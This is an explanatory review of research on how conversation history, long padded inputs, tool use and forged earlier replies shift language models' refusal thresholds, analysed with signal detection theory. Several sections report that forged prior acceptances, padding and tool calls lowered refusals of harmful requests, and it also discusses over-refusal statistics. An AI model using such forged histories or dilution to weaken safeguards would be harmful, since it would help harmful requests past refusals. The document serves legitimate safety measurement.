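# How repeated requests change what language models refuse, within a conversation and across memory

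## What a refusal threshold is and how a shift in it can be measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to decline certain requests, like requests for help with a fraud or a weapon, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

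A model may answer a request at the start of a conversation and refuse the same request fifty messages later, or the reverse. Earlier exposure to a kind of request can make a model less inclined to refuse it, which is called desensitization, or more inclined, which is called sensitization. Habituation, the fading of an animal's response to a repeated stimulus, is a narrower idea with its own criteria. Desensitization and sensitization are hard to identify because a refusal rate can change for reasons that have little to do with caution.

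### Why a model with fixed weights changes its answers

A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its context, the text it is given. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the context grows with each turn. At turn 50, it consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), all fifty user messages and the model's forty-nine earlier replies. The model's answers can therefore change during a conversation even though its weights do not.

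This input includes the model's own earlier replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much those replies matter on ordinary tasks such as coding, arithmetic and database queries. They took finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of these conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result.

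*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) points the same way. On real conversations, models that read a reduced history often did about as well as models that read all of it, and in multi-turn mathematics, deleting the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost performance. Neither study is about refusals, but they show that an earlier reply usually has no effect on a later one, that it occasionally has a decisive effect, and that researchers can test for this by editing the earlier reply. An earlier reply that accepted or refused a request is called a precedent.

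Earlier user messages also carry over into later requests. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026), who works at an AI-search company, applied simple word-matching rules to 8,133 real conversations. In 50.3% of a commercial sample and 44.8% of a public one, the user had earlier stated a requirement, such as a budget, that the last message left out. A final message like "Which one would you pick?" is only part of a request, so comparing the same request across different histories requires one that stands on its own.

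Past exchanges can affect a refusal through the current conversation's context, and also through persistent memory. Some assistants keep notes or records after a conversation ends and add them to the context of later ones. Because these records outlast the original chat, a user or experimenter who opens a new chat may not be starting afresh.

Conversation history can also affect filters outside the model. These are separate classifiers that inspect the exchange and can stop it, whatever the model would have written. A refusal from a classifier, with no reply from the model, is called a provider block. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these blocks from refusals the model writes. A block arrives as a successful response in which the field giving the reason for stopping is set to "refusal", while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text.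 After a block, developers must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because continuing without doing so "will result in continued refusals". To someone who sees only the chat window, this looks like a model that has become more cautious, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Two numbers instead of one

Suppose that every request gives a model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A harmless question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program contains an alarming word, and a fraudster can word a harmful request politely. The model refuses when the evidence passes a certain level, called its refusal threshold.

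Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint sights and sounds, offers a way to estimate the threshold from behaviour. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. Then

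d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d', measures how far apart the harmful and harmless groups are, in units of their spread, as inferred from the model's refusals. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. The lower c is, the less evidence of harm it takes for the model to refuse. Both formulas assume that the evidence in each group follows a normal curve of the same width. This assumption is made for convenience and is not known to hold for language models.

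A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones at first, but only 80% of the harmful ones after a long conversation. That drop could happen in two different ways.

| | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After a threshold shift | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | +0.45 |
| After a loss of discriminability | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

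For the model whose threshold shifted, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(4%) is −1.75. The difference is 2.59, almost unchanged, and half the sum with its sign reversed is 0.45. This model now refuses fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The model that lost discriminability refuses fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones. To refuse 90% of harmful requests again at a d' of 1.68, it would have to refuse about 34% of harmless ones.

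A test that contains only harmful requests cannot distinguish the two cases, because it shows a fall from 90% to 80% in both. Research on human attention has had the same problem. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) reviews decades of work on people who watch for rare targets and catch fewer of them as time passes. Most accounts of the decline relied on the detection rate alone and treated the fall as a loss of sensitivity, although observers who had only become more reluctant to report a target would produce the same numbers.

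Adding harmless requests helps only if the model already refuses some of them. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when false alarms start near zero, a more conservative criterion cannot lower them further, so the shift looks like a loss of sensitivity. This problem arises easily with language models, since a capable model refuses almost no plainly innocent requests. The harmless requests in a test therefore have to look more harmful than they are.

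Requests close to the threshold are hard to find. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings and always in a fresh context. For each model, at most one of the 300 was refused between 40% and 60% of the time. Each model either refused or answered the rest consistently, or did one much more often than the other. A threshold could therefore shift a fair amount without crossing many requests, so an unchanged refusal rate is weak evidence that the threshold stayed the same.

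If a long history made every request look more harmful to the model by the same amount, the two numbers would change exactly as they would if the threshold had dropped, and even a better test could not separate the two explanations. "Threshold" here therefore describes behaviour, and c does not identify a specific mechanism inside the network.

### Evidence that the threshold moves on its own

The decomposition would be of little use if d' and c always moved together, and the most direct evidence that they don't comes from system prompts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) held the requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote eight families of system prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each family came in three degrees of explicitness and three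 wordings, which makes 72 prompts. They tested thirteen models. Ten open-weight models received 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, from two public test sets, HarmBench and XSTest. XSTest supplies the safe requests that look sensitive. The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study because of the cost. A small language model sorted the replies into six kinds, and only outright refusals counted as refusals.

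The average c was 0.302 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.553 for prompts that put answering first, and all thirteen models shifted in that direction. If d' stays at about 2.4, these averages correspond to refusing roughly 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusing-first prompts, and 74% and 4% with the answering-first prompts. The family of prompt also affected discriminability (d'), but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors, was 0.08 for d' and 0.286 for c.

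Varying how explicit the instructions were separated changes in the criterion, c, from changes in sensitivity, d', more clearly. As the instructions went from vague to explicit to explicit with a rule for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d' did not differ significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The choice of model affected both measures far more than any prompt did.

The result for the three proprietary models rests on little data. The matched set shared by all thirteen models has eight unsafe requests, so under any one prompt a single changed reply moves H by 12.5 percentage points. The automatic labels are also rough. A human rater agreed with them on 72 of 105 replies, though they disagreed most over replies that offered a safe alternative, and the labels matched 18 of the 21 replies that the rater called refusals. More important for the question of repetition, Gupta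 and Tanwisuth did not vary conversation history, which they name as an open question. Their study shows that text in the context can shift the threshold and leave discriminability roughly unchanged, but it does not test whether repeated requests have this effect.

Two studies of agents, models that take actions as well as write, find the same separation outside refusals proper. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), where the response of interest is declining to act, one generation of DeepSeek models differs from the next almost entirely in its criterion. There c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d' went from 1.27 to 1.32. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, moved the criterion deliberately, by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activity and then by training the model on its own altered copy. The training produced no significant change in sensitivity. (Their signs run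 the other way from those for refusal, because the response they count is acting.)

Dong and colleagues caution that values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable, because the zero point of c is the midpoint of whichever examples a test contains. A study of repetition therefore has to use the same requests at every length of history.

A study also has to define refusal beforehand. Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals and scored the predictions twice, once counting partial refusals as refusals and once counting only full ones. The choice changed the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points, because these models often decline one part of a request and help with another. It also reversed the order of GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The definition could matter in a long conversation too. If a model moved from refusing outright to declining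 but offering something related, counting only full refusals would show desensitization, while counting partial ones as well would show no change.

### When a shift is the right response

Nothing so far makes a shift an error. In signal detection theory the best place for the threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Under the same assumptions as before, the best setting is

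c = ln(β) / d', where β = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of refusing a harmless request / cost of answering a harmful one]

With equal costs and even odds, β is 1 and the best c is 0. If earlier messages raise the probability that this user wants something harmful from 50% to 80%, β falls to 0.25 and, at a d' of 2.56, the best c is −0.54. A model that followed the rule would refuse about 97% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate would more than double, but that would be the right response to the evidence available. People adjust in a similar way. Skinner and Giesbrecht list target frequency, instructions and rewards among the things that shift an observer's criterion.

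Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should answer, unless the user says they want to know in order to kill their sister. Claude may then be "more wary for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user claims to have been joking or asks for something else. Context can also make Claude more willing to answer, as when someone who asks about maximum doses appears to be a doctor. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) builds a benchmark for this second kind of shift, in which simulated users with a benign purpose are refused and continue the conversation. A model would also be making a mistake if it stayed just as guarded while their purpose became clear.

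A request that is harmless by itself may not be harmless after a threat, so an experimenter who keeps the original label will count justified caution as a false alarm. Someone has to label each request in the context of its conversation. Repeated requests are hard to label because it is debatable how much repetition reveals about the person asking. Trying the same forbidden question ten times does suggest something about that person, but someone who asks ten different questions about drug interactions may just be a nursing student.

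### The experiment that would isolate repetition

The ideal experiment uses a set of probes, fixed requests whose answers the researcher compares across histories. Each probe has a harmful and a harmless version, worded as similarly as possible, and both lie near the threshold. The researcher first presents each probe with no earlier requests, to get the direct baseline, then presents it after one, five, twenty and fifty requests of the same kind, each time in a new conversation with persistent memory switched off. At each step, the researcher uses the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) to calculate c and d', which show whether the threshold shifted or the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless requests changed. The experiment needs large samples, because with 100 harmful requests in each of two independent conditions, a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% is only about two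 standard errors.

Several things change as the number of exposures grows, and each could produce a shift by itself. Wording is the easiest to overlook. People who ask again usually rephrase, and the new phrasing may be a different request, so the probe has to use identical wording every time.

Controlling for length requires a comparison history that is equally long but unrelated to the probe. Li and colleagues offer a model for this. In 264 of their conversations, they repeated the neutral word until it was as long as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version. This suggests that the content of the replies, rather than their length, mattered on those tasks, though refusals might behave differently.

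Researchers can test the effect of precedents by editing replies in the same way. They keep the user's messages fixed and replace the model's earlier acceptances and refusals with neutral text. If the shift remains, the requests caused it; if it disappears, the model was following its own earlier replies. Li and colleagues also replayed some conversations unedited, because a model that regenerates its replies may do better or worse by chance. The effect of the edit is the difference between the edited and unedited replays. Researchers can also write the earlier turns by hand. This forged history gives them full control over the precedent, but it may contain replies that the model might never have produced.

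Inferred intent is harder to hold constant, because a run of similar requests gives the model information about the user whether or not the experimenter intends it. Comparing related with unrelated histories helps, provided that the design includes both answered and refused requests of each kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a related request that the model answered, a related one that it refused and an unrelated one that it refused. It lacks an unrelated request that the model answered, so, as the paper notes, it cannot separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of a refusal.

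A study should record blocks by a provider's filter separately from the model's own replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth recorded empty, blocked replies this way and left them out of the scoring, so that the filter's decisions weren't counted as the model's. But leaving them out can bias a study of repetition. Blocked requests are unlikely to be a random sample, and if a filter blocks more of them as the history grows, H at turn 50 is calculated from a different set of requests than H at turn 1. Computing the rates both with and without the blocked replies would show how much the exclusion affects the results.

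## Long inputs without repeated requests

Repeating a request also makes the context longer, so part of any apparent desensitization or sensitization may be an effect of length. Fifty exchanges can put twenty thousand tokens (pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word) before the probe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which tracked models under pressure for up to 101 turns, states that its results do not show that accumulated context is the only cause of the decline it reports. Researchers can measure the effect of length more directly by filling the context with text unrelated to the request.

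### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. It has harmless tasks for comparison and 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. They used the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. The models could do these tasks without padding, so any failure with padding would presumably be due to the padding.

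They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of other text, either before the task or after it. The padding consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages on the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. A rubric scored how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, and a language model judged whether the agent had refused. Each setting had at least three runs. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task:

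| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 40% or 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

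The table has two figures for Grok 4 Fast because the paper is inconsistent. Hadeliya and colleagues write in their abstract that the refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but in the results section they write that it became "half as high" at 200,000 tokens, which would be about 40%. Only the direction of the change is reliable. For GPT-4.1-nano, the direction depends on the amount of padding. That model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept falling.

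GPT-5's high rate isn't directly comparable with the other models' rates. GPT-5 often declines by offering a harmless alternative, and the judge used for the other three models missed such refusals, so the researchers used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5. They also accessed the models through commercial services that may run their own filters, so some refusals may have come from those filters rather than the models.

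The refusal rates in the table come from tests in which the model reads the task first and then up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In a chat, the history comes before the latest request, so the order matters when applying these rates. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding first, the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast on harmful tasks declined more slowly. They suggest that the models perform better when the instructions are close to the point where they have to act.

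Of the four kinds of padding, the descriptions of other tasks most resemble a history of earlier requests, since some of those tasks are harmful. GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks were lowest with this padding and highest with fiction. A low score could mean either that the other harmful tasks made the model more cautious or that it had trouble finding its own task among similar ones, and the score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

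### Refusal rates when the model is failing

The refusal rates are hard to interpret because padding also lowered scores on harmless tasks. Between no padding and 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that fails to follow its task may apologize and stop, which a judge could count as a refusal, or it may produce irrelevant text, which a judge would probably not count.

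Let p be the share of runs in which the model still follows the task, r the share of those runs in which it refuses, and q the share of the failed runs that the judge labels as refusals. Then

observed refusal rate = p × r + (1 − p) × q

If r stays at 5% and q is 75%, a fall in p from 100% to 50% raises the observed rate to 40%. If r stays at 80% and q is zero, the same fall in p lowers the observed rate to 40%. These values of q are invented for illustration, but they reproduce GPT-4.1-nano's rise and the milder version of Grok's fall with no change in how either model treats tasks it has understood. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suspect that some of the added refusals "could be triggered by something other than safety training".

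The problem would remain even if a study also measured refusals of harmless tasks. Failed runs pull the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards the same value, q, which makes discriminability (d') appear to fall. The criterion (c) can appear to move in either direction, depending on q. Researchers studying refusals in long inputs therefore need to check whether the model understood the task in each run.

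Hadeliya and colleagues separated refusals that came straight after the task description from those that came after the agent had already used a tool. Delayed refusals were a small part of the total, but their share grew with the amount of padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that starts a harmful task and then declines to finish it has evidently followed the instructions. These cases suggest that long inputs can delay a refusal, which a single refusal rate does not show.

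Many models of this generation became less competent on long inputs. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

### Tests on newer models

A test avoids part of this problem if it doesn't count confused replies as compliance. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as the control condition of a larger experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 plainly harmful requests from a public test set and inserted each, word for word, at a random position in the text of a book, followed by a neutral question about the inserted material. The input contained either no book text, 16,000 tokens of it or 64,000 tokens. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only if the reply fully carried out the harmful request,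 and any lower score counted as safe.

Across 15 models, the average share of safe replies was 100% with no book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to 92% and GPT-4.1 to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash fell much further, from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. The other fourteen averaged between 97% and 98% at both lengths, so quadrupling the text made almost no difference for most models.

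Under this scoring, a model that fails to find the request counts as safe. Gemini 3 Flash's fall is more convincing than Grok's because the model had to find the request and complete it to score as unsafe. For the same reason, the other models' high scores are less reassuring than they look. Fu and colleagues also had GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, retrieve harmless requests from the same kind of text, and its accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its safety score on harmful requests stayed at 99%, but it may have missed the request in some of the replies counted as safe.

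The requests were also easy. All 15 models scored 100% on them without padding, so the requests probably lie far enough above the refusal threshold that a moderate shift would not have changed the result. The inputs were also fairly short by current standards. According to Epoch AI, a research group, GPT-5.6 models accept up to 1.05 million tokens and Claude models up to 1 million, about sixteen times the longest input in this test.

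*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that leave more room for refusal rates to change. It tests 11 models on harmful questions paired with images, taken from three benchmarks. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they could first use tools to zoom in, read text in the image, tag objects or run code. Even without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 20.8% of the requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.1%.

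Every model refused less often when it had tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The drop was 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, an open-weight model. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effect in the five proprietary models. The benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the result could mean that the models had a higher threshold for refusing or that they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

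Takehi and colleagues offer dilution as one explanation, in which tool outputs accumulate between the request and the answer and make the harmful purpose less prominent. In support, they report that among requests a model had refused without tools, failures became more frequent as tool calls increased. But the models chose how often to call a tool. A model that is going to refuse has little reason to make several tool calls first, so models may have made more calls because they were already going to comply.

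Two of their other tests give better evidence. In one, the zoom tool secretly returned the original image unchanged. Models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time with this fake tool and 34.0% with a real one, so what the tool showed them made almost no difference. In the other, the experimenters inserted the request and image a second time just before the final answer, and the failure rate dropped by 7.6%, as we would expect if dilution were the cause. The models refused more often after reading the same request twice, but the test does not show whether this was because of the second copy or because the request was close to the answer.

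Tool calls lengthen the input, but a model that has called a tool has also begun to work on the request, and that alone may make it more likely to finish. Takehi and colleagues found that intermediate steps weaken refusals by a few points in recent models. They counted tool calls and did not vary the number of tokens independently, so their study does not show how much of this effect is due to added text.

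### Length compared with content

Li and colleagues used a repeated neutral word to separate the effect of length from that of content on ordinary tasks. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, applied a similar control to rules of behaviour, though the rules concerned formatting, not harm. Twelve models worked through a simulated software fault after reading a file with eight rules. Three of the rules required something, such as a fixed incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

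In some runs, the models also received descriptions of twenty cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. This raised the share of runs in which the model broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then tested only these two models with the descriptions replaced by neutral ones of similar structure and at least equal length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so most of the increase came from the subject matter of the tool descriptions. The estimate for Llama is weak, because with 180 runs in each condition a difference of 7.3 points is less than two standard errors.

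Rules also failed without added padding as the conversation went on. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 runs. Gamage attributes the decline mainly to the growing distance between the rules and the reply, but considers another explanation for the difference between bans and requirements. A model that has included the incident number in every earlier reply has examples to copy, while leaving out a bullet point provides no example. By the same reasoning, a bullet point it did write could encourage another.

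Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training, whereas these models got their formatting rules from a file a few turns earlier. Gamage notes that nobody has yet tested whether more consequential bans, such as one on disclosing passwords, decay at the same rate. For refusals, the study is mainly useful as a warning that a comparison history of equal length can still have its own effect if its subject competes with the task.

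### Harmful text among harmless text

The padding in most of these tests was harmless or meaningless. In a history of repeated harmful requests, much of the text is harmful, and if models simply became desensitized, they would react less to harmful text when surrounded by it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the share of harmful sentences in numbered lists drawn from three collections of social media posts and comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list, and the lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens. Three small open-weight models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. Each setting had 128 randomly drawn lists.

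As the harmful share rose, the models flagged more sentences as harmful, and a larger proportion of those flags were correct. Both results could occur without any change in the threshold. A model that always catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones would flag 23% of a list that is 5% harmful and 50% of a list that is half harmful. The proportion of its flags that were correct would rise from 17% to 80%.

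The models also caught a larger proportion of the harmful sentences, which is more telling because that proportion would have stayed the same if their threshold and discriminability had been constant. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that when the harmful share rose from 25% to 50%, the models became worse at recognizing harmless sentences, most clearly in longer lists. More hits together with more false alarms is the pattern of a lower threshold, meaning that the models needed less evidence to call a sentence harmful when more of the sentences around it were harmful.

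This is the opposite of what simple desensitization predicts, and it is a sensible adjustment. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ratio β that sets the best threshold is 19 when 5% of sentences are harmful and 1 when half are. At a d' of 1.68, the best criterion therefore falls from 1.75 to 0. The models seem to have made part of this adjustment without instructions, perhaps because a list lets them estimate roughly how many of its sentences are harmful. They estimated that number better than they identified which sentences were harmful.

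By contrast, the models missed more harmful sentences when the researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones constant. The researchers also presented every sentence alone as a baseline. LLaMA-3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech collection when it saw them alone, although only 38% were labeled as hate speech. It caught a smaller proportion of harmful sentences in lists than alone, whatever share of the list was harmful. So the surrounding text made the model less likely to flag a sentence overall, and harmful surroundings offset some of that reduction.

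These results measure how well models label harmful sentences, not how often they refuse harmful requests. The models had a definition of harm, examples and an explicit instruction to look for it, while a chat assistant has to notice a harmful request while trying to help. Labeling a sentence as harmful also doesn't require a model to give up a task, as refusing does, and a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. Finally, the sentences were other people's remarks, presented all at once. In a conversation, the requests come from one person, and the model has already accepted or refused each one before the next arrives.

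## The same request after an earlier acceptance or refusal

Experimenters can test how an earlier answer affects a later one by writing the earlier answer themselves. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with computer security questions in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. Their benchmark, 3R-Bench, contains 150 questions posted on a public question-and-answer site. Fifty are benign, with a clearly legitimate purpose. Fifty are ambiguous, because the technique has both defensive and criminal uses or it is unclear whether the person has permission. The other fifty are high-risk. Three security experts reviewed the candidates and kept a question only if all three agreed on its group.

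Eight models first answered each question in an empty conversation, as the direct baseline. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. They then answered the ambiguous questions again after a forged history in which a user had already asked the same question twice and received the same reply both times. That reply accepted the request in one version of the history and refused it in the other. The final question was worded exactly as in the direct baseline.

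Yang and colleagues sorted the outcomes into four kinds: refusal, compliance, a provider block, and what they call bounded assistance, a useful reply that leaves out the operational part. A reply that gave the full capability counted as compliance even if it came with warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, although it was also one of the models under test. Three experts reviewed 200 replies without seeing its labels and, after discussion, agreed with it on all 200.

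With 50 ambiguous questions and eight models, each history has 400 outcomes:

| History | Refused | Bounded assistance | Complied | Provider block | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct baseline) | 9 | 76 | 301 | 14 | 75.3% |
| Two forged refusals | 35 | 128 | 231 | 6 | 57.8% |
| Two forged acceptances | 7 | 57 | 324 | 12 | 81.0% |

In 106 of the 400 pairs, the request was complied with only after an earlier acceptance, and in 13 only after an earlier refusal. Compliance was 23 percentage points higher after an acceptance, with a 95% interval of 17 to 30.

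Most of the change was between full and bounded assistance. Outright refusals rose from 2% to 9% after forged refusals and hardly changed after forged acceptances, so counting only refusals would have shown a much smaller effect. The forged replies mainly shifted the threshold at which a model starts to hold something back, which is lower than the threshold at which it refuses altogether.

All eight models complied less often after forged refusals than when asked directly. The drop ranged from 2 of 50 questions for Qwen3-Next to 19 of 50 for GLM-5. The gain after acceptances was less evenly spread, with GLM-5 and MiniMax accounting for 20 of the net 23 extra compliant replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, complied with 47 questions when asked directly, 39 after refusals and 35 after acceptances. Copying a precedent can't explain the drop after acceptances, so the repeated request may itself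 have made this model more cautious.

### How far the threshold moved

Forged refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points, three times as much as forged acceptances raised it. Some of that difference could arise because models already complied with three quarters of the questions, so compliance had less room to rise than to fall. Converting the rates with the function z largely corrects for this. If the evidence of harm in the questions stays the same, a change in z(compliance) equals the change in the threshold.

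The direct rate of 75.3% corresponds to a z-score of 0.684, compared with 0.197 for the rate after refusals (57.8%) and 0.878 for the rate after acceptances (81.0%). The threshold therefore fell by about 0.49 standard deviations after refusals and rose by about 0.19 after acceptances. Yang and colleagues do not make this conversion, and it treats eight different models as one. The fall is about 3 times the rise in percentage points and still about 2.5 times the rise in standard deviations, so the limited room for the rate to rise explains little of the asymmetry.

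The repeat experiments cast more doubt on the claim that earlier refusals have a larger effect than earlier acceptances. In one, five models answered 20 questions three times under each history. They complied 93.0% of the time when asked directly, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances, so the fall after refusals reappeared but the rise after acceptances did not. In another, all eight models answered ten questions in three rounds, the first of which reused the main results. Across the three rounds, they complied 196 times out of 240 when asked directly, 171 times after refusals and 216 times after acceptances. In threshold units, that is a fall of 0.34 and a rise of 0.38, so refusals did not have the larger effect.

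Neither set of questions represents all 50. But a forged refusal has an effect in every version of the experiment, while the effect of a forged acceptance varies in size and once changes sign. It is fairly clear that an apparent refusal makes these models less likely to comply. It is still unsettled how much an apparent acceptance makes them more likely to comply, and how much the two effects differ in size.

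After two forged refusals, the models still complied with 397 of 400 benign questions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppression does not extend uniformly to benign tasks. That is true of the percentages, but it doesn't follow that the models applied the precedent selectively, because a uniform shift in the refusal threshold would produce almost the same percentages.

Yang and colleagues report a direct compliance rate of 199 in 200 for half of the benign questions. If that rate holds for the other half, z is 2.58, and subtracting 0.49 gives a predicted rate of 98.2%, or about 393 of 400. If the true direct rate is 99.9%, the prediction is 398. An observed count of 397 fits either case reasonably well. The benign questions are so far from the threshold that a shift of half a standard deviation changes the response to almost none of them.

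The design also makes it impossible to calculate discriminability (d') for the forged precedents. The benign questions came only with forged refusals and the high-risk questions only with forged acceptances, so neither type of history has both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that d' requires.

### When the earlier request was a different one

If earlier replies make models more or less cautious about a particular kind of request, replies on another subject should have little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this with 20 of the ambiguous questions and forged earlier replies of matched length. They added a third history, in which the assistant had twice helped with an unrelated request about resetting a password. Of the 160 outcomes for each history, the models complied in 67 after refusals, 108 after the unrelated acceptances and 123 after acceptances of the same question.

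Accepting unrelated requests reproduced 41 of the 56 extra compliant replies, nearly three quarters of the gap between an accepted and a refused history. The other 15 replies, or 9.4 points, depended on accepting the same question.

This could mean that any acceptance makes a model more willing, or that the unrelated history has no effect and the refusals lower compliance. A direct baseline for the 20 questions would help decide between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

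Other evidence favours the second reading. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open-weight models contexts containing both harmless and harmful requests that an assistant had answered. Adding harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a later harmful request, had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-oss-20b. Ordinary helpful exchanges therefore do not seem to make models in general more willing to comply with harmful requests.

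Dai and Patel also tested earlier versions of OLMo. In the version trained only to imitate example answers, harmless examples did raise compliance with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next stage of training, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. This suggests that, at least in this model, training strengthened the distinction between helping with harmless requests and helping with harmful ones.

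The refused history also differs from the others in what the user does. Asking again after two refusals shows persistence, which a model could reasonably treat as information about the person, while asking again after two full answers is only strange. The lower compliance after refusals might come from the forged replies, the apparent persistence, or both. A refusal of an unrelated request would supply the precedent without the persistence. 3R-Bench has no such condition, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes one, using refusals that the models made themselves.

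### When the conversation went through the task in steps

In another part of 3R-Bench, compliance fell even though the assistant had helped throughout the conversation. Yang and colleagues took 25 questions from each risk group and wrote dialogues that began with the original question, after which the assistant helped with each stage of the task. The user then asked for another version of the result. Models complied in 445 of 600 cases (74.2%) when asked the original question directly, and in 343 of 600 (57.2%) at the end of these dialogues. In a repeat with 20 questions and five models, compliance fell from 78.0% to 39.0%.

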